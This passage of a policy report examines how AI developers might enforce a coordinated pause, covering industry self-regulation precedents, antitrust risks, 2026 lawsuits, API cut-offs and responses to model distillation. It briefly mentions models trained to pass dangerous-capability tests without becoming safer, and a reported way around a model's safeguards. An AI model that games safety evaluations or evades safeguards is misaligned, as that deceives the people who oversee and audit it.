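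The results also don't prove that dirty firms joined the program for cover, because most of the 1990 members had probably joined the trade association for other reasons before the program existed. However, firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 also tended to pollute more than similar firms, which fits the idea of joining for cover better.

### What outside certification could change

By 2002 the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's falling pollution mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited their research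 with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

The reforms came after the period King and Lenox studied, so their results cannot show whether certification worked. An outside auditor can stop a company from exaggerating its progress. But an auditor who certifies a management system checks procedures, and a plant with excellent written procedures may still pollute heavily. Certification also adds only monitoring, with no penalty unless a company that fails an audit loses its membership or gets worse treatment from customers, insurers or regulators.

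Later work still stressed the program's weak incentives. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) draws on the original study and two later ones to discuss three problems: poor performers that join for cover, members that make little effort, and firms that benefit from the industry's better image without contributing. King concluded that successful programs usually have both impartial checks and an outside threat behind them, such as regulation or pressure from campaigners.

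### Firms that do not compete for customers

There were also fewer nuclear utilities to organize, and King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced competition between them. When Peach Bottom closed, a utility in another state could not simply take over its customers, so it had little to gain by exaggerating the plant's faults and could share what it knew about a faulty valve without helping a rival. According to the *Oil & Gas Journal*, regulated utilities worry less about antitrust law than oil companies do. Some utilities now compete with one another, and INPO expects members not to use its information for commercial advantage.

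Chemical companies sold to the same customers, and there were far more of them than nuclear operators. A large company with a famous name had the most to lose from the industry's bad image. In the earlier example, a utility with seven times as much at stake as the others would expect to lose 70 a year from the badly run plant, so it would gain even if it paid the full cost of 60 itself. King and Lenox similarly suggest that companies like DuPont may have found it worthwhile to support Responsible Care even if smaller firms did nothing. But DuPont could also protect its reputation by improving the industry's publicity, which was cheaper than disciplining a competitor and didn't require anyone else's consent.

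AI developers are few, like the nuclear utilities, but they compete for customers, like the chemical companies. If B and C ran an institute that told A's board to replace its management or stop a training run, they could take some of A's business while A recovered, so they would probably need less encouragement to punish than the utilities did. But A's directors, unlike Philadelphia Electric's, would have good reason to doubt the institute's motives.

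King and Lenox propose that an industry leave penalties to "informed outsiders", who can investigate each firm and have nothing to gain from punishing it. AI developers could hire such people as inspectors and promise to obey them. If one developer broke that promise, the inspectors would need a regulator or insurer with power over that developer, or they would have to ask the other developers to impose the penalty.

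## The coordinated pausing proposal and competition law

When an inspector catches a developer breaking its word, someone still has to punish the developer. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) compares four ways of dividing inspection and punishment among developers, auditors and governments. Its proposal is narrower than a permanent limit on computing power, because developers would stop only after someone found a dangerous model.

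### From a failed test to a resumed project

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any already in use, and publishes no related research.
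3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer, preferably under outside supervision.
5. The developers resume work only after reaching a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Under coordinated pausing, developers compete normally until a model fails a test, so the scheme should burden them less than a permanent limit. But developer A could cheat by skipping the tests, hiding a failure, continuing to train in secret or resuming early. Developers B and C would also be tempted to cheat, because A's failure would oblige them to stop work on models that might have passed every test.

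Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, and how similar another model must be for its developer to have to pause too. Similarity could be judged by design, size, training data or amount of computing power. B would favor a definition that excluded its own model, so the firms would need to agree on one before the first failure.

### Who would punish a developer that kept going

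In the mildest version, developers promise nothing but face public pressure to publish their test results and to pause when the results are bad. Outsiders would learn of a breach mainly from whistleblowers, and would probably never hear about a dangerous model that a developer supplied privately to one client. Alaga and Schuett consider this version the easiest to start but the least desirable, partly because public attention may fade if pauses are rare.

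Developers could instead sign a contract. An outside body would run the tests, the developers would monitor one another, and an independent arbitrator would settle disputes. A developer that broke the contract would pay a penalty, much as cartel members that sold more than their quota had to compensate the others. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could make pausing a condition of membership.

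Under the third version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. The auditor tests every developer's models, tells the other developers when a model fails, and decides when work can resume. Alaga and Schuett think this is close to the best compromise between what society needs and what developers would accept. But the auditor is mainly a monitor and has no power to stop a developer that resumes work without permission. It also depends on the developers for income, and if they could choose among several auditors, a lenient one might win more business.

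A law could require testing and pausing, and have a regulator investigate and impose fines. This is the only version of the proposal with a neutral enforcer, and Alaga and Schuett want governments to adopt it eventually. They warn that legislation takes time, that developers may lobby to weaken it, and that a government may want its regulator to be lenient with the industry.

Alaga and Schuett specify who would monitor and enforce each version. The costs in the last column are inferences from their design:

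| Version | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | What punishing costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Employees who speak out and outside researchers | The public, the press and customers | Time and attention |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The other developers, through contractual penalties | Legal fees and antitrust risk, less any money they collect |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor, under its contracts | A client's fees and possibly a lawsuit |
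| Legal requirement | The regulator | The regulator | Public money and political support |

In theory, the pausing agreement solves second-order free riding, because B and C would profit from collecting a penalty from A. But the penalty would have to be very large to deter A. Suppose ignoring a pause would earn A an extra $2 billion, and B and C had a 40 percent chance of proving the breach. A would expect to profit unless the penalty exceeded $5 billion. Alaga and Schuett recognize that a developer might keep working and pay the penalty, and they suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also doubt that developers would sign a binding agreement.

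### Honest tests and false alarms

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The experts seem to have been less willing to accept competitors checking on a pause. Inspection by rival developers was among the least popular ideas in the survey, although more respondents supported it than opposed it.

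Alaga and Schuett also worry that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold the others back and that, if there were several auditors, a developer that was behind might do the same to catch up. They hope that open testing methods and whistleblowers would make such dishonesty risky. A pause triggered this way would resemble the punishment of cooperators in the public-goods experiments.

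Developers, even honest ones, might also train a model, deliberately or not, in ways that improve its test results without making it safe. They could also release a different model from the one the auditor examined. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, changed between outside testing and release. A computing provider could detect such a change by comparing digital fingerprints of the two models.

A pause may also be followed by a jump in capability, because developers restricted to small models could keep improving their methods during the pause and then apply the improvements all at once. Safety research can contribute to the jump, since some techniques for making models safer also make them more capable. Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that a pausing firm's capability stays fixed, so it may overstate how much a real pause would improve safety.

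### Two tests under the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Under the *rule of reason*, a court decides whether a restraint is unreasonable by weighing the agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Some agreements, including those between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, are instead illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering their justification.

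The law firm Holland & Knight expects the choice between these tests to decide whether a pacing agreement is legal. Competitors that agreed to stop developing and releasing products would appear to be restricting output. If a court saw the agreement as a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit competition, it would probably rule the agreement illegal even if the safety argument were compelling.

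A court might not treat a coordinated pause as per se illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football games, because teams cannot produce a football season without some agreements. It still struck down the limits. AI developers could similarly argue that nobody can sell safe advanced AI without common rules, but this argument is harder to make for firms that already sell their models separately.

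Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports two lawyers' views on how developers might justify an agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that preventing a catastrophe increases output, and that the law protects restrictions that are secondary to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had made their position worse by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols that led to later releases. Such a proposal would probably be safer legally, but if each firm still chose its own timetable, the others would have no agreed limit to enforce.

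Safety may not count as a benefit even under the rule of reason. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned an ethics code that stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and an industry cannot defend itself by arguing otherwise.

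The engineers' ban covered simple projects as well as complicated ones, whereas a pause after a failed test would be much narrower. That might help developers show that they had restricted no more than necessary, but it would not answer the Court's objection to the type of argument. The legal researcher Felstead (2026) accepts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never dealt with them, but he doubts that a company's chief lawyer would want to spend years litigating the question.

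### The evidence a working agreement leaves behind

A Section 1 case needs proof of an agreement, and Felstead argues that the features that would make a pause effective would also supply it. A written commitment records what each developer promised. Notices about failed tests and checks on compliance show the developers coordinating their decisions, and a penalty for defection shows that they meant the promise to be binding. A secret cartel can try to hide such records, but AI developers would need to disclose theirs if they wanted the public to trust the pause.

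Felstead therefore sees little legal risk in voluntary pausing and a high risk in a pausing agreement. A shared auditor is easier to defend because each developer has a separate contract, but one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. A legal requirement to pause would remove most of the risk, since firms that obey a law are not conspiring.

Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to reduce the competition-law risk without a new law. Developers could each commit to pausing without discussing it, and could report dangerous capabilities to one another without mentioning any plan to pause. Alaga and Schuett also advise against retaliating against developers that don't take part. This advice may be legally prudent, but it would make joint punishment much less effective, because a developer considering a breach might not know how the others would respond, and the others could not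 plan a response together.

Antitrust law still lets a developer make one threat, which is to race if a rival breaks a limit, because racing is competition. The developer could announce, without consulting anyone, that it will hold back only while its rivals verifiably do the same. Courts generally do not treat parallel decisions made without an agreement as a violation. Anthropic came close to such an announcement in an essay that Felstead discusses, where it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so.

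The punishment that could endanger everyone thus carries the least risk under competition law, while targeted penalties that rivals organize together carry the most. Separate announcements also leave the firms without a common limit, so B might think it was keeping its word while A thought B was racing.

### A private court in the garment trade

The Supreme Court dealt with a system of joint punishment in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941). The guild's members made women's clothes and textiles and wanted to stop other manufacturers from selling cheap copies of their designs. They agreed not to supply any shop that stocked copies. More than 12,000 retailers signed up to cooperate, but over half did so only because they feared losing their supplies.

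The guild had what it needed to enforce its own rules. It registered designs, sent inspectors into shops and ran tribunals to decide whether a garment was a copy. It also audited members' books and fined those that sold to banned retailers. The audits and fines dealt with second-order free riding much as the Flemish merchants' rules had.

The Court ruled the scheme illegal, partly because the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own courts and punishments. The guild could not defend itself by arguing that the boycott was a reasonable response to copying. The Court said manufacturers could not band together to punish copying even if every state treated it as a wrong. AI developers would face the same objection if they jointly cut off a rival for reckless development, even if the danger were real.

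Later cases left more room for some penalties. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled a member, an office-supply retailer. The Court held that this was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Expelling an AI developer from a group that only shared general safety advice might therefore survive a legal challenge. Refusing it access to essential chips or models would be much riskier legally, especially if the companies in the group dominated the market.

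Contractual penalties may also be unenforceable, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise if doing so would bring about what antitrust law forbids. In *Kaiser Steel v. Mullins* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a company to resist paying money it had promised by arguing that the promise was illegal. Developer A could sign a pausing agreement, break it and make the same argument when developer B demanded the penalty. An arbitrator would not solve this, because B would still need a court to make A pay.

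The contract would then work only if it were self-enforcing. In the earlier example of compensation between two firms, A paid 3 after cheating because it expected a worse response from B if it refused. The contract could specify what A owes, but B would still have to threaten that response to make A pay.

The risk of prosecution could give the defector a counter-threat. The Justice Department offers immunity to the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, and that member can also face lower civil damages. If prosecutors treated a pacing agreement as criminal, A could respond to a threat of punishment by threatening to confess and report the others. Prosecutors might never treat an agreement as criminal if the firms had published it and justified it on safety grounds, but B and C would have to consider the possibility.

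### A car cartel over clean technology

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and makes them void. Its examples include agreements to limit technical development.

The European Commission applied the article to carmakers that had collaborated on technology for cleaning exhaust gases and then agreed not to do better than the law required. According to Clubic, they were fined about a billion dollars. The carmakers held back a technology that would have reduced harm, whereas AI developers would be holding back one they thought dangerous. But the case shows that competitors can break European law by agreeing to slow innovation, even if they don't fix prices.

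Article 101 also exempts agreements that improve production or promote technical progress if consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is indispensable, and substantial competition remains. Developers could argue that a short pause makes later progress safer. They would have to show that no milder measure would work, which might be difficult if each could test and delay its own models.

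### Who wants a waiver

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to pace AI development. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the US government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

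According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety rules but said the company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei and Altman may disagree less than they appear to. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the companies' talks were apparently about cooperating on safety rather than agreeing to slow development. Amodei's plan could extend to joint limits on computing power and on using AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight. Companies can probably warn one another about a security flaw without an antitrust waiver, but agreeing on such limits would be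 much riskier legally.

Federal officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law already permitted legitimate work on safety.

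The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) published antitrust experts' anonymous answers to a question about cooperation on slowing AI. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. Several recommended the business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and objected to any weighing of safety against competition, because officials could then use other social goals to excuse cartels.

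The authorities have given companies little recent guidance. Aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the authorities withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026. A 2014 policy statement covers sharing technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily settle whether rivals can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

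Guidance would also protect developers only from the officials who issued it. Felstead points out that state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy, and that private parties can sue for triple damages. A favorable letter from the Justice Department might help developers persuade a judge, but it could not prevent a lawsuit. An exemption passed by Congress could offer much stronger protection, and critics fear it more for that reason.

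Some of those critics see the safety argument as cover for a cartel. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called it a ruse. The critics are right that a developer helping to set a safety threshold could choose one that its rivals' models would fail. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some smaller technology companies also feared a waiver would strengthen the industry's leaders.

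Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. This does not prove that the companies' fears about AI are insincere, since a firm can believe that a slowdown is necessary and still profit from how it writes the rules.

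### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make a subscription less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and are seeking triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

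*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' supportive replies as acceptance. It also uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. If the court accepts this reasoning, a developer that openly asks whether an agreement is legal may strengthen the case against itself.

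According to Tom's Hardware, the plaintiffs accept that AI development may need to slow down but object to private companies arranging a slowdown among themselves. Their argument that competitors may not jointly decide that "competition is too dangerous" closely follows *Professional Engineers*.

Proving that an agreement exists may be the harder task. Several executives praised the idea of pacing, but praising it doesn't commit them to a limit, a starting date or a penalty. The companies can argue that they shared an opinion and promised nothing. A pact too vague to restrain a developer would also give a court less to condemn, while inspectors and fines would make the plaintiffs' case much easier.

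Damages could be large even if each subscriber lost little. If 40 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, the total would be $480 million, or $1.44 billion after tripling, and each participating company could be liable for all of it. But the plaintiffs would have to show how much better the products would have been without the alleged agreement, which would be hard to measure. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on their claims.

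### The exemption in the defense bill

In July 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced a bipartisan bill that would give AI companies a limited exemption from antitrust law so they could share information about certain threats. Google supported it. The bill's text, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), covers risks such as a hostile country stealing a model, a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and a loss of control over critical infrastructure.

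A related House proposal, Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, went further. It proposed protecting companies that exchange information or assistance solely to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks, including through delay. That might cover talks about a pause. A fine or boycott against a developer that refused to delay would be much harder to classify as "information or assistance", so even this exemption might allow rivals to plan a pause together but not to punish a firm for breaking it.

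Supporters tried to pass an antitrust exemption in the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Senate proposal had become part of the bill.

The House passed its version of the bill, but the Senate failed in July to begin debate on its own, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on December 1 that members of Congress were still pushing to add other measures to the year-end bill. It remained unclear whether the final version would include the antitrust exemption.

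## Cutting a rival off from models, computing power and shared information

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to organize a boycott, but a company can usually decide on its own to stop selling to a competitor. AI developers have many chances to do this because they sell to one another. Most of them sell other companies access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. Programming tools such as Windsurf and Cursor use APIs to offer models from several developers.

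### Three cut-offs by single companies

In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would lose nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3.x models. Windsurf stopped offering those models directly to free users and discounted Google's Gemini instead. Windsurf had been willing to keep paying, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), written before the AI company Cognition bought it.

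The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports how Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision. He mainly cited reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, which would have meant Anthropic lost little revenue from the cut-off, since it could sell the same capacity to someone else. He did not accuse Windsurf of breaking any rule. In July Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by July 16 all paying Windsurf users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

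At the end of that month, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, which quotes Wired's report. OpenAI replied that it had used Claude for standard benchmarking and safety work, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025).

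When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, it made an exception for safety tests, and OpenAI did not retaliate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. Neither company appears to have announced a return to full access. The cut-off probably did OpenAI little harm, because OpenAI had strong models of its own and released GPT-5 the following week.

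In August 2026, OpenAI threatened to cut off Cursor after SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, bought the company for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor on November 12 because it could not trust Elon Musk's companies to keep to its terms. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI had no complaint about Cursor's own conduct.

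Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, Cursor's chief executive said, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have reached those models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Anthropic, a competitor, was ready to take the business OpenAI was giving up. It promised Cursor more computing power for Claude on the day OpenAI announced its decision, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

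OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came. On December 2 it reached a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and widens access to the most advanced ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The threat to cut off access may have won OpenAI those protections. Or OpenAI may simply have wanted the revenue before going public, as TechCrunch speculated according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The companies have published too little of the agreement to show which explanation is right.

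None of these cases involved a developer punishing unsafe development or a broken agreement to hold back. In the Windsurf case, Anthropic acted against a paying customer because a competitor might buy it, which is closer to the misuse of penalties that worries critics of joint punishment.

### The joint response to copying

The closest thing to joint punishment among AI developers is their response to distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but their terms forbid competitors from distilling those models without permission.

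Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a developer checking accounts one at a time might miss much of the copying.

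Developers can find such networks more easily if they share information, and they could already do so through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Sharing is voluntary, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, so a member that withholds information does not break the agreement. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

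In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) added unauthorized distillation to the Forum's concerns, because a copier can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help them detect distillation. Neither the companies nor the Forum has published that information. This evidence suggests that the Forum is used for monitoring, while each company decides for itself what to do about an account suspected of distillation.

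Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that its measures include software that recognizes suspicious patterns of use, stricter checks on new accounts, and changes to its models and API. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it and Microsoft were banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. As far as is known, Google did less. It shared information and, according to The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors*, warned of attempts to copy Gemini.

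The copying continued after the American companies began their joint effort. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, nearly four months after it had publicly accused Moonshot and two months after Bloomberg reported the joint effort. Z.AI, which Anthropic had not named in February, had also copied from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The American companies may still have made copying slower or more expensive, but they have published no figures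 that would show it.

Copiers get around a ban by buying access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. When one route closes, their software automatically switches to another. The agencies therefore recommended that developers also subtly change their answers to suspected copiers, to make the copied data less valuable. A developer could also send these customers to a weaker model without telling them.

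Secret penalties could harm many innocent customers. Suppose one heavy user in 1,000 is a copier, and a detection system catches 90 percent of copiers but also flags 1 percent of honest users. For every copier it catches, it flags about 11 honest users, who would get worse answers without knowing why and could not appeal. Sharing evidence between companies could reduce these errors, provided the companies don't repeat one another's mistakes.

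### What the accused side can say

The accused companies can argue that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic and the American agencies both accept that it is legitimate in itself, and Fortune (2026) asked where copying ends and standard practice begins. Musk called distillation an industry standard after admitting that xAI had trained on OpenAI's outputs. The agencies list xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, so xAI has apparently both copied a rival and been copied.

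This defense works better for the technique than for the fraudulent accounts. A company that disguises its identity to get around a ban presumably knows that the seller objects. But the accusation comes from competitors and their government, and some of its details are doubtful. The agencies include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. As written, this cannot be right, because DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

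It is also hard to tell how much the Chinese companies gained, because the number of requests does not measure how much the copied answers improved a model. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, and call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data.

### Why a broken limit would be harder to punish

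When one developer blocks a rival that copies its model, other developers have more reason to block that rival too. If OpenAI blocks Moonshot, Moonshot can send more of its requests to Anthropic, which then has more to lose unless it also blocks them. Medieval embargoes had the opposite effect, since merchants who kept trading could earn more when others stopped. Because each developer protects its own work by blocking, second-order free riding (leaving the punishment to others) is a minor problem among developers. It remains a problem among resellers, who earn money from the traffic and lose nothing when someone copies a model.

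American companies also lose little by punishing a copier. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so cutting off copiers there loses it no business that it wanted to keep. Copiers often buy flat-rate subscriptions and use them around the clock, and a seller would rather lose a customer who pays $200 a month but uses $1,000 worth of computing power. The American companies also don't depend on the accused firms to keep an agreement with them. OpenAI had more to lose with SpaceX, an important customer, and it dropped its planned cut-off even though Musk had admitted a breach.

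Suppose that developers A, B and C have agreed to limit computing power and A exceeds the limit. B and C can refuse to sell A their models, but A has its own, and it may have broken the limit because it was about to take the lead. The stronger a developer is, the less this penalty would hurt it. Even a weak developer could use open-weight models instead, which anyone can download and keep using. Cursor built one of its programming models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

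B and C could also stop sharing information with A through a body like the Forum. The Forum's members are not known to have punished anyone this way, and withholding some kinds of information would be dangerous. If B found a way to make most models help with a biological weapon and did not warn A, criminals could use the method on A's model, and the public would suffer for A's breach. B and C could more safely withhold research that makes models more capable, but close competitors already share little of it.

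### Cloud and chip suppliers

Computing power is harder for A to replace. A cloud company that rents computers to A can see how much A uses and could stop a training run within hours. A chipmaker's refusal to sell would take longer to slow A down, because the chips already delivered would keep working. No cloud or chip company is known to have cut off a leading developer for moving too fast.

Suppliers would be reluctant to cut off a developer they have invested in. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, then worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. If a cut-off reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Microsoft would lose about $13.5 billion on its shares, as well as the payments for the canceled services.

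Anthropic has ties to more suppliers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in it by late 2024, and Google owned about 14 percent of it in early 2025. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The next month it committed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft, which would supply it using Nvidia chips. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Later deals have probably changed the size of these stakes.

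Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Clubic, which cites TechCrunch. If SpaceX cut Anthropic off and the computers stood idle, it would lose $15 billion a year. When computing power is scarce, though, it could rent them to someone else. If it quickly replaced 80 percent of the income, it would lose $3 billion a year, and it would also hold back a competitor of its own model, Grok. Google competes with Anthropic too. Suppliers like these might be too willing to punish Anthropic, which would have good reason to distrust their accusations.

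A developer with several suppliers is also hard to cut off and monitor. If Amazon alone cut Anthropic off, Anthropic could try to buy more from Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, and each would be tempted to sell, as merchants were tempted to trade during an embargo. Each supplier sees only the computing it provides, so suppliers would have to combine their records to check whether a developer was within a limit on its total computing.

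Governments have already used this kind of power. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order covered some of Anthropic's own employees. According to Open Source For You, Anthropic took both models offline worldwide for 18 days because it could not check its users' nationality. The outlet also reports that the order followed a warning from Amazon researchers who had found a way around the models' safeguards. If so, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, helped bring about a penalty that would have been very expensive for it to impose itself.

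The Commerce Department has also announced a rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, according to UA.News. A cloud company that obeys such a rule still loses the customer, but its competitors have to turn that customer away too.

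## What AI companies committed to in 2026

A cloud company that ignores a Commerce Department rule risks a legal penalty. AI developers that break the promises they made about their own work in 2026 mostly risk criticism. The promises and proposals came in five stages:

| Commitment | Rule | Monitor | Penalty | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional offer, June | Slow down or pause if other leading developers do | A verification system that nobody has built | None, though Anthropic would keep developing | Built in, if the others do not stop |
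| Employees' statement, July | None; it asks the government to help make a slowdown possible | None | None | None needed |
| Amodei's three-step plan, September 12 | Admit outside evaluators now, agree on limits later | Evaluators working inside each company | None unless governments add one | Anthropic could withdraw its own promise |
| White House accord, September 29 | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor for each company | None | None stated |
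| Anthropic's measures, November 30 | Delay one large training run, among other steps | Possibly METR, whose staff work inside Anthropic | None | Anthropic could change its mind |

None of the five set a common limit on the speed of development. If A had raced ahead in 2026, B and C would have had no agreed rule to enforce against it.

### An offer that waits for someone else to start

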